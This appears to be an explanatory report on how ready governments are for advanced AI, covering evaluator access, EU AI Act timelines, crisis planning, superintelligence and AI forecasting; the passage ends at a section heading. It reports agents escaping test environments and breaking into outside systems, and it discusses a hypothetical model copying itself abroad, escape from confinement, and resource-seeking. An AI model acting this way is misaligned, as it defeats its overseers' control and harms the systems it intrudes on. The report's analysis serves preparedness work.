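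In October six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, received office space and hardware from Anthropic, along with access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. Other evaluators have less access, and the most restricted need permission to publish.

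METR says on its website that it has a partnership with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. That is useful, but METR relies on donors for money and on companies for access. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, so either could pick a more lenient one next time.

The Pentagon has had more ordinary trouble filling posts and finishing planned work. In 2022 it assigned one of its offices to oversee the responsible use of military AI. By February 2026 that office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for the work, according to a 14 October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI strategy were incomplete in April, Military Times reported.

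The working council for responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Staff in four parts of the department told the GAO that closer cooperation could have eased problems they ran into during those months. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised. The department has since agreed to address its staffing needs and give the council a formal charter.

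The unfilled posts are only indirect evidence that the Pentagon is unready for AGI, because most of the 64 tasks concern AI the military already uses. But the office with those vacancies belongs to the organisation whose head sits on the section 1535 committee on AGI. If the Pentagon could not fill seven posts for a problem it had recognised in 2022, it is hard to be confident that busy deputies will handle a less familiar one well alongside their other work.

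### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams, and contained no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, while the EU's governments and Parliament were still working on the text. They added rules for general-purpose models before reaching a deal in December 2023.

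The law came into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce those duties until a year later. The rules for high-risk uses, which were the core of the original proposal, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect a few days before that date postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, the National Law Review reported. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

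One way to measure the wait is to count how many times AI's time horizon doubled during it. Negele and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months, but METR's measurements since March 2024 imply roughly three and a half months. The last column of the table therefore uses seven months until March 2024 and three and a half after that.

| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Doublings since the proposal, at seven months each | Doublings with the faster pace from March 2024 |
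|---|---|---|---|
| Political agreement | December 2023 | 5 | 5 |
| Law in force | August 2024 | 6 | 6 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 7 | 10 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 9 | 13 |
| First high-risk duties | December 2027 | 11 | 18, if the pace continues |

Eleven doublings multiply the time horizon by about 2,000, and 18 multiply it by about 260,000. On the faster measure, the wait began when AI could handle tasks that take a person about eight seconds. These figures describe benchmark tasks, mostly in software, and doubling the horizon does not double a system's danger or usefulness. The final row is the least relevant to AGI, since a hiring program can be high-risk under the law without being especially capable. For frontier models, the fairer figure is the 9 to 13 doublings before the Commission could enforce anything.

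The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The EU's AI Act may soon face its first serious test. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Reuters summarised on 4 December. The plan follows disclosures by both companies that their agents had got out of test environments. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no jurisdiction because the Act exempts research.

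If those lawyers are right, the Act has a large gap in its coverage of AGI. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased models, which the company uses to do research. A law that applied only once a company sold a model might never cover the models driving an intelligence explosion. Legislators had good reasons to exempt research, since they did not want a university to seek approval for every experiment. But they probably did not have in mind a laboratory where AI models do much of the research on AI.

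### Could a government handle an AI emergency?

Governments usually plan for emergencies by estimating the likelihood and damage of each, then preparing for the worst combinations. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Planners did not expect a virus that people without symptoms could spread, so much of their preparation helped little against Covid-19. The method suits AI even less, because experts disagree widely about how likely AI emergencies are. The assessment behind Britain's register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and treats AI as a long-running problem rather than a possible sudden emergency.

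Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose starting from what a government must be able to do. They first collect scenarios of four kinds, chosen for variety rather than likelihood: loss of control, people using AI to seize power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For loss of control, they vary whether the dangerous ability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already been improving itself. They look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

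Next they list government capabilities, each made up of an action and its target, such as "contain" and "computing power". For each capability in each scenario, a rater asks whether the government would need it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater also scores how much the capability would help and how much damage using it would do.

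Suppose that late on a Saturday night, an unreleased American model copies itself onto computers rented under a false name in a Marovian data centre. Marovia needs to be able to cut off the model's computing power, because nothing else would stop the local copies. Cutting it off would help greatly if every copy were in Marovia, but less if others were running abroad. Switching off the whole data centre would stop the local copies but might take hospital records offline, so Marovia also has to be able to find the right machines.

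To do all this before Sunday morning, somebody would have to receive the warning from America, decide which agency was in charge, reach an engineer at the data centre and have legal authority to order the shutdown. Marovia can find out whether its officials could improvise this by holding an unannounced drill. If the duty officer rings three ministries and each suggests calling another, the country does not have the capability, whatever is written about resilience in its AI strategy.

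Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of 65 capabilities. In the loss-of-control scenarios, 62% of the pairings involved something a government would need but could not improvise. The figure was lower for cyberattacks, at 36%, because existing security agencies could do part of the work. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government that had built 11 of them might still fail.

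The team is rightly cautious about these numbers, because its own members did the rating, no capability had more than two ratings, and no government has tried to contain a runaway frontier model. They also rated what a hypothetical competent government could do and left testing real ones for later. Britain already has a suitable process for such a test, but not yet a set of AI scenarios. Its officials assess 23 national capabilities for responding to emergencies, and in 2026 outside challengers tested that assessment for the first time.

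The more robust finding is that mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top both among measures that would help in most futures and among those that do little collateral damage. A government could therefore name a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis now, at almost no cost, without first deciding whether it believes AGI is coming.

### Is the gap narrowing?

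Preparation has clearly advanced in some areas. A year ago the Commission could not fine the developer of a frontier model, and METR did not have employee-level access at Anthropic. Britain now has a Cabinet committee on AI, and its institute will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street. Burnham told MPs that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet but was now "extremely relieved" that he had. Companies have also slowed down a little. WSOC-TV reported that Anthropic is delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety.

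The technology has moved faster over the same period. If METR's central estimate is right, and a government takes a year to recruit a testing team, Anthropic's models will make what used to be two years' worth of progress before the team starts work. Anthropic's six-week delay helps, but it offsets only a small part of that.

Attackers are adapting too. Burnham said that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Part of the rise may come from victims getting better at recognising AI's involvement, but they would have to have improved a great deal to explain all of it.

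The gap between preparation and the technology probably widened in 2026. The evidence of faster progress comes mainly from one company and has wide error bars, but most of the evidence that governments are catching up consists of new money, committees and powers that have yet to produce results. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If people who study AI research were surprised, officials who see only the released models will probably be surprised again.

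### Doesn't law always trail technology?

A sceptic could accept all these figures and still see little reason to worry. Americans drove for decades before federal rules required seat belts in new cars, starting in 1968. Few people think Congress should have written crash standards in 1900, when nobody knew what cars would become. Regulators who waited could learn from real accidents. The AI Act's history partly supports this view, because the 2021 draft did not address the systems that soon mattered most.

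But the comparison with cars is weaker than it looks. Road deaths mounted over many years, and any police force could count them. Cars also worked much the same way in 1968 as in 1938, so rules that arrived late still fitted. With AI, a few companies hold the important evidence, and the technology can change completely while a bill is going through parliament. People die when a seat-belt law comes late, but governments can still pass a better one, which they might not be able to do after a loss of control over AI.

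Law sometimes follows a new technology quickly. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in July 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, and put a civilian commission in charge of the technology. Congress could act that quickly largely because the government had built the bomb, so it already employed the scientists and owned the secrets, whereas private companies employ the scientists and own the secrets behind frontier AI.

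Officials who fear writing useless rules too early could therefore begin to reduce the lag with a right to inspect, which would not go out of date when the models changed. For example, a law entitling Byrne's committee to read METR's full assessment in confidence would not have to define AGI or predict when it will arrive.

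## Why is a mind smarter than ours hard to picture?

Governments prepare for floods and wars partly by imagining them. Officials can picture a flooded town because they have seen one, and they can guess what an enemy general will do by putting themselves in his place. Neither approach works well for a superintelligence, because nobody has encountered one and anyone who tries to think like one has only a human mind to do it with.

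### Vinge's wall

The best-known statement of the problem is Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals mostly solve problems at the speed of natural selection, while people can try out ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines would outpace people just as dramatically. He called their arrival a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

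Vinge had already run into this difficulty as a novelist. Writers who tried to work out carefully what technology might do felt "an opaque wall across the future" getting closer. He once tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. In a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, he recalled that the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else".

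The 1993 essay does not explicitly explain why the wall is there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, later stated the reason more precisely, saying that you would have to be as smart as the smarter agent to know exactly what it would do. *Vinge's Principle* limits this claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that a child who has learned the best moves can draw against any superintelligence.

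### What chess shows

Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict its next move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. So when its programmers built a program that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to predict its moves, but they still knew it would try to win. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty. As an agent gets more capable, we become less sure what it will do and more sure that it will succeed.

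His everyday example, in *Belief in Intelligence*, is a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict where the car will end up without being able to predict any of the turns.

Chess ratings allow us to put numbers on this. According to ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae*, published by the Irish Chess Union, a player's expected score in one game depends only on the difference between the two ratings. For the weaker player it is

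E = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the stronger player's lead in rating points. A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. If an engine is rated 770 points above a world champion, 10^(770/400) is about 84, so the champion's expected score is 1/85, or about 1.2%. In 100 games the champion might hope for two draws and no wins. Yet the champion could not reliably name the engine's next move in any of them. Someone who guessed each move correctly half the time would foresee every engine move in a 40-move game about once in a trillion games.

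The actual gap may be larger. Magnus Carlsen led the human ratings in August 2026 with 2823, according to ChessTV's *World ranking* (2026). The engine Stockfish 18 was rated 3829 and 4093 on the lists for two chess variants in Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (2026). But engines earn those ratings against other engines, so subtracting Carlsen's rating gives only a rough idea of the gap. The formula is also less reliable for gaps this large. Official rating calculations treat any difference above 400 points as exactly 400, according to ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*.

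Yudkowsky uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to argue that predicting a win is different from vaguely predicting moves. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your forecasts of the next move are identical for both players, but you would bet on Deep Blue to win and on RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, you probably missed a reason it was good, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

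A reader of *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves perfectly by working through its program on paper. This is true in theory, but the person would be carrying out the machine's calculations without matching its ability at chess. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

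The chess comparison is weakest for predicting outcomes, which is where governments most need it. Yudkowsky can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows Kasparov wants to win. But companies train AI models without being able to write down their goals precisely, and the agents that broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026 did things their developers had not intended. People who don't know a smarter AI's goals can predict only that it will achieve them. Chess also has a fixed list of legal moves, whereas an AI system might pursue its goal by hacking, bribery, persuasion or some method nobody has thought of.

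People can predict some things about a machine without knowing its goal. If explorers found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could infer that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Energy, money and computing power are useful for almost any purpose, so officials can reasonably expect a capable system that pursues long-term goals to try to acquire them.

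Uncertainty about what an AI will do is no reason to relax. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* uses the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that AI will be fine because nobody can predict how it will go. Someone playing Stockfish for money can't predict its moves either, but should still expect to lose.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

How hard it is to imagine a superintelligence depends on what makes it superior. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions of three forms, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

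Speed is the easiest advantage to imagine. In a passage reproduced in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom describes a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He says a dropped teacup would seem to it to fall for several hours, but a cup takes about half a second to fall from someone's hand, so the fall would seem to last less than an hour and a half. The error is minor, and readers can catch it because speed is simple enough to check with arithmetic.

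Large numbers of minds are nearly as easy to picture. Suppose a company ran a million copies of one good researcher, at ordinary human speed but without sleep or holidays. A person works about 2,000 hours a year and a copy would work 8,760, so the copies would do the work of about 4.4 million people. An official could estimate the copies' electricity bill and ask which problems they could divide among themselves. The copies could not shorten a drug trial that had to follow patients for two years.

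William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, do a similar calculation for the whole world. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many copies each year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI came to match all human researchers and the trends continued, it would do about 25 times as much research a year later and more than 600 times as much after two years.

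These sums measure labour, which does not turn into discoveries at a fixed rate. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact online. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times as fast, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little faster than one.

Even this rough arithmetic fails for the quality of thinking because, as Grace points out, there is no obvious way to multiply quality by a number. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever produce a human insight. In 1999 Kasparov played a game against "the world", in which four strong players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed and voted on them. Kasparov won, and adding another ten thousand voters probably wouldn't have changed the result.

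Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence described a sped-up human mind, which he called "weak superhumanity". Government plans are likely to have the same bias, because a finance ministry can model ten million extra workers but not a kind of insight that no worker has ever had.

### A century of change in ten years

Even the forms of greater intelligence that we can describe with numbers are hard to imagine living through. To help, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. In their version, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months.

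In an imagined, faster version of history, the Cuban Missile Crisis takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy decides how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in 20 minutes. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

AI would speed up technology much more than people. If human thought sped up along with everything else, the same history would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to living through the whole century at its normal pace while being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

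Institutions with fixed timetables would struggle most. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. The EU took five years and four months to go from proposing the AI Act to being able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. At ten times the usual pace, technology would change as much in that time as it did between 1925 and 1978, when aircraft went from biplanes to jumbo jets.

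The exercise shows what such a decade would be like but is not evidence that one is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue separately that AI is likely to drive a century's worth of progress in under ten years, though they accept that fields that depend on slow experiments would lag. AI advisers could help governments keep up by summarising evidence and drafting laws, though ministers would still need time to read the drafts, argue and agree.

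### Human motives, film robots and Einstein

People who cannot picture a superintelligence tend to picture something familiar instead, often a person. They wonder whether the machine would be grateful to its makers, resent its work or want revenge. Vinge pointed out that millions of years of evolution have left humans inclined to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign. It might also lack the pity that restrains most people.

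Vinge himself used a human stand-in when he argued that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and over several such years the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. This is persuasive about what the prisoner could do, but the prisoner wants to escape only because the reader would. A machine would need some other reason, such as being unable to finish its task if somebody switched it off.

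Fiction provides another stand-in for a smarter mind. *Vinge's Law*, in Yudkowsky's wording, holds that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. A screenwriter can tell the audience that a machine is a genius but still has to write its plan, and the heroes must be able to defeat that plan in about two hours. The machine therefore tends to explain itself and to have a weakness the heroes can exploit.

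Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed the British public for a paper published in 2019, and 25% of respondents thought AI meant robots. The researchers also presented eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, made people more excited than concerned. The survey cannot show how much films shaped these views, since people also read the news and worry about their jobs.

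The evidence that films have influenced presidents is clearer. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his top general whether it could really happen, and 15 months later he signed a directive on computer security. The film did some good, but officials acted on the risk of break-ins and not on the risk of putting a machine in charge of nuclear weapons. In 2023 Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI before signing his executive order. An aide said it gave him more to worry about, but he had already encountered AI-generated fake images and voices, so the film can have been only part of the reason for the order.

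A subtler mistake is to picture intelligence as a scale that runs from a slow learner to Albert Einstein and ends there. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* defines "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The definition is easy to grasp because everyone has some idea of a Nobel laureate, but it encourages readers to imagine a machine only slightly smarter than the smartest people.

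In chess, skill extends far beyond the best humans. Carlsen is rated about 1,000 points above a good club player rated 1,800, and Stockfish is roughly another 1,000 points above Carlsen, even by the lower of its two ratings. A club player who imagined the best possible chess as a slightly improved Carlsen would be badly wrong. People disagree about whether general intelligence has a single scale like this.

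### Can people oversee a mind they cannot follow?

Institutions also rely on the assumption that minds are roughly alike. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled can understand each other's reasoning. Rost tests this assumption with an imaginary AI system, far more capable than any human institution, that has limited authority over a task such as checking compliance with a treaty. Humans can suspend or dismiss the system, and it sincerely tries to do its job.

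Rost finds that the arrangement fails four of six requirements for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures. Several AI systems could check one another, so that one system's failure would not be a catastrophe, and an independent body could stop the system from expanding its mandate. Fixing the other two would require new political theory. Citizens of a democracy are owed reasons they can follow, and on one influential view of freedom they must be able to challenge whoever governs them, even if they are governed kindly.

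People may be unable to follow a machine's reasoning because it is secret or because it is beyond human understanding. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, even though its developer kept the workings secret. Rost calls this opacity, and disclosure would in principle remove it. Incomprehensible reasoning would stay that way even after full disclosure, because it would involve steps that no human mind could take.

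The paper's most useful finding is that safeguards that normally back each other up would fail together. Even when a central bank explains itself badly, legislators with economists on their staff can check whether it met its inflation target, question its governor and appoint a replacement.

Suppose instead that Marovia lets a superintelligent system run its electricity grid, and the system closes a coastal power station for a month. Engineers can see that the lights stayed on, but they can't tell whether the lights would have stayed on without the closure. Parliament can demand an explanation and still has the legal power to dismiss the system, but its members cannot judge the explanation and have no way of knowing whether to use that power.

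An obvious objection is that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail a test built from theories of human democracy. Rost replies that the test is not rigged, since existing institutions get mixed results on it. This only partly answers the objection, because the two deepest failures follow almost directly from defining the AI as beyond human understanding. Rost accepts that if the AI's reasoning turned out to be merely opaque, giving citizens reasons would become a technical problem.

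People can also check some work they could not have done themselves. No mathematician could read the whole Riemann proof with care, but a computer could check it. This works because a proof is either valid or invalid, and people can trust a comparatively simple program to check which it is. No such program can check whether a budget is wise. Rost suggests restricting an AI's authority to areas where people can judge it by results, which would rule out many of the decisions a government might most want superhuman help with.

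### Could a superintelligence do anything?

A superintelligence would not have unlimited power, because getting something done takes more than intelligence. In a passage excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Amodei compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, who are little use once the planes run out. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on his argument, includes slow experiments, missing data and human resistance among the constraints. Someone who accepts that a superintelligence would be unpredictable may overlook these limits and assume it could do anything, which would make planning pointless because no precaution could make a difference.

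Even a mind smarter than ours would be limited by the information it has. If a spy encrypts a message with a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused, no mind can recover the text by reasoning, though a clever one might trick a clerk into handing over the key. The limit on weather forecasting is less absolute. If the errors in a forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and a better mind working from the old measurements could not make up the difference.

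Physics also limits how far AI can progress. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out that simplified models of an intelligence explosion implausibly let progress run to infinity, when improvements in software, chip design and chip production must all level off eventually. Large gains in computing also don't necessarily transform everything else in proportion. According to a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, computing power has improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human existence.

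The physical ceiling on intelligence may nevertheless be far above the human level. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, written to accompany a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed 1,000 successive transistor operations to do the work of one neural signal, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person. This estimate concerns hardware and does not show that anyone knows how to build such a mind.

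Officials therefore have the most to gain from studying the limits that would take effect early. To build ten thousand armed drones in Marovia, a system would need a factory, motors, batteries and probably several months, and customs officers could notice the motors arriving. It might need only a convincing email to get the finance ministry's passwords.

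## Why do people misjudge how fast AI is advancing?

People make a well-documented arithmetic mistake when they use past measurements to judge how fast AI is improving, even though this should be easier than picturing a superintelligence. Expert forecasters have often expected AI to pass tests years later than it did. Some famous AI researchers made the opposite mistake and promised machines that came decades late or have still not come, which gave officials a reason to be wary.

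### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so the increases keep getting bigger. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate such growth, usually by expecting something closer to a straight line.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria measured the bias in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). In one task, people saw an invented pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for five successive years and had to predict its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to give less than a tenth of the correct answer. Explaining exponential growth to them did not help, and neither did daily experience with growth processes.

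People also make this mistake with household finances. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman used American surveys from 1977 and 1983. Interviewers asked people how much they would expect to pay in total if they bought $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. Someone who expected to pay $1,200 might say 20%. The true rate is about 35%, because the buyer owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Nearly everyone guessed too low. The more biased households borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar ones, though this does not prove that the bias was the cause.

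Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast tested for the bias in late March 2020, as the coronavirus spread through the United States. In the first of three studies, Americans saw the growth in cases as roughly linear, and conservatives did so more than liberals. Suppose a town has 100 cases and the number doubles every three days. It will have 3,200 cases after 15 days, but someone who expects 100 more every three days will predict 600.

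In the other two studies, Lammers and colleagues told some participants to avoid the bias. Those participants gave higher estimates of the virus's growth, and this increased their support for social distancing. So a warning can work, although one failed in 1975. In another 2020 experiment, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that wording helps too. People made smaller errors when they read how long cases took to double than when they read a daily growth rate. When asked how much time a measure would gain, rather than how many cases it would prevent, the median participant answered correctly.

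None of these experiments was about AI. Wagenaar and Sagaria counted an answer as correct if it continued the pattern, but real growth can slow down or stop, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect. An official whose forecast for AI falls below the current trend may be biased or may have a good reason to expect a slowdown.

### Projecting the British government's figures

According to figures from the Government Office for Science, AI time horizons rose from about 4 minutes to 12 hours in the 23 months to February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or one doubling about every three months.

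Somebody who thinks in straight lines would notice that the horizon had grown by about 31 minutes a month. Another year at that pace adds a little over six hours, which gives about 18 hours in February 2027. Continued doubling gives

12 hours × 180^(12/23) ≈ 180 hours

or more than four working weeks. The two people have the same data, and one expects ten times as much as the other.

METR's latest figure, from November 2026, is about 40 hours, or a working week. Faisal cites OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one model that has reached it. METR plots models by release date, so the fair comparison is with the projections for September, when Astra came out.

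| Date | Straight line | Continued doubling | METR's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| September 2026 | 16 hours | 58 hours | About 40 hours |
| February 2027 | 18 hours | 180 hours | Not yet known |

The estimate from continued doubling was closer, though nearly 50% too high. The straight-line estimate was well under half the true figure. But this result depends on the date chosen. Counting to METR's publication in November, the straight line gives about 17 hours and doubling gives about 92, so each is off by a factor of a little over two.

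### What the time horizon leaves out

A horizon of a week does not mean that an AI system works alone for a week, or that a manager could safely give it a week's work. METR calculates the figure by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the model, which amounts to

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of only 10.

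Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who set the times were new to the project, much like new employees. An experienced employee might finish the same work far sooner. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, so the 12-hour and 40-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

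The trend seems more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this has not been tested.

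The horizon is much shorter for real work. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Even a 100-fold gap would close after about seven doublings, or around two years at the benchmark's recent pace, but Naam finds that performance is improving more slowly on real work than on the benchmark, so the gap is widening. Still, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October.

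METR has also tested AI on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But the newest models were close to METR's standard, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. An official would be badly misled by using the 40-hour figure to estimate how many civil servants AI could replace, or by assuming that AI's judgement was not improving.

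### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI models would do on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022, almost the score forecast for three years later.

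Exponential growth bias explains only part of this error, because a score capped at 100% cannot keep doubling. Google had trained Minerva further on scientific papers, had it attempt each problem many times, and used the most common answer. The forecasters had underestimated how much such techniques could raise scores in a single step.

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The specialists' median date was 2030, and they gave AI an 8.6% chance of doing it by 2025. The superforecasters' median date was 2035, and they gave it a 2.3% chance by 2025. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

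One unlikely event proves little, since things with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But when the institute scored the tournament in 2025, it found that both groups had also expected slower progress on four AI benchmarks. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

The institute's newer survey has had similar trouble. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results of 2026 settled two of them. The experts had thought the event more likely than not, so their forecast was not strictly wrong, but they had allowed 15 years for something that took about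 one.

The panel's 2026 forecasts come close to testing whether exponential growth bias affects predictions about AI. On 20 April, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. If it kept doubling every three and a half to four months, it would reach six to eight hours. Experts who knew the trend may have deliberately bet on a slowdown. But most of the increase they expected by the end of the year had happened by 8 May, before the survey had closed, when METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

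The same panel's forecasts for AGI are much later. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's date for it is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047. The experts' figures therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The definition accounts for some of the delay. To count as AGI, a system must beat 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. A government could face enormous disruption from a system that failed this test because it was bad at a few professions.

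The panel has raised its estimates of AI's likely impact by 2040, which it rates on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The average for the superforecasters, who had been more sceptical, rose further, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Forecasts that were too fast

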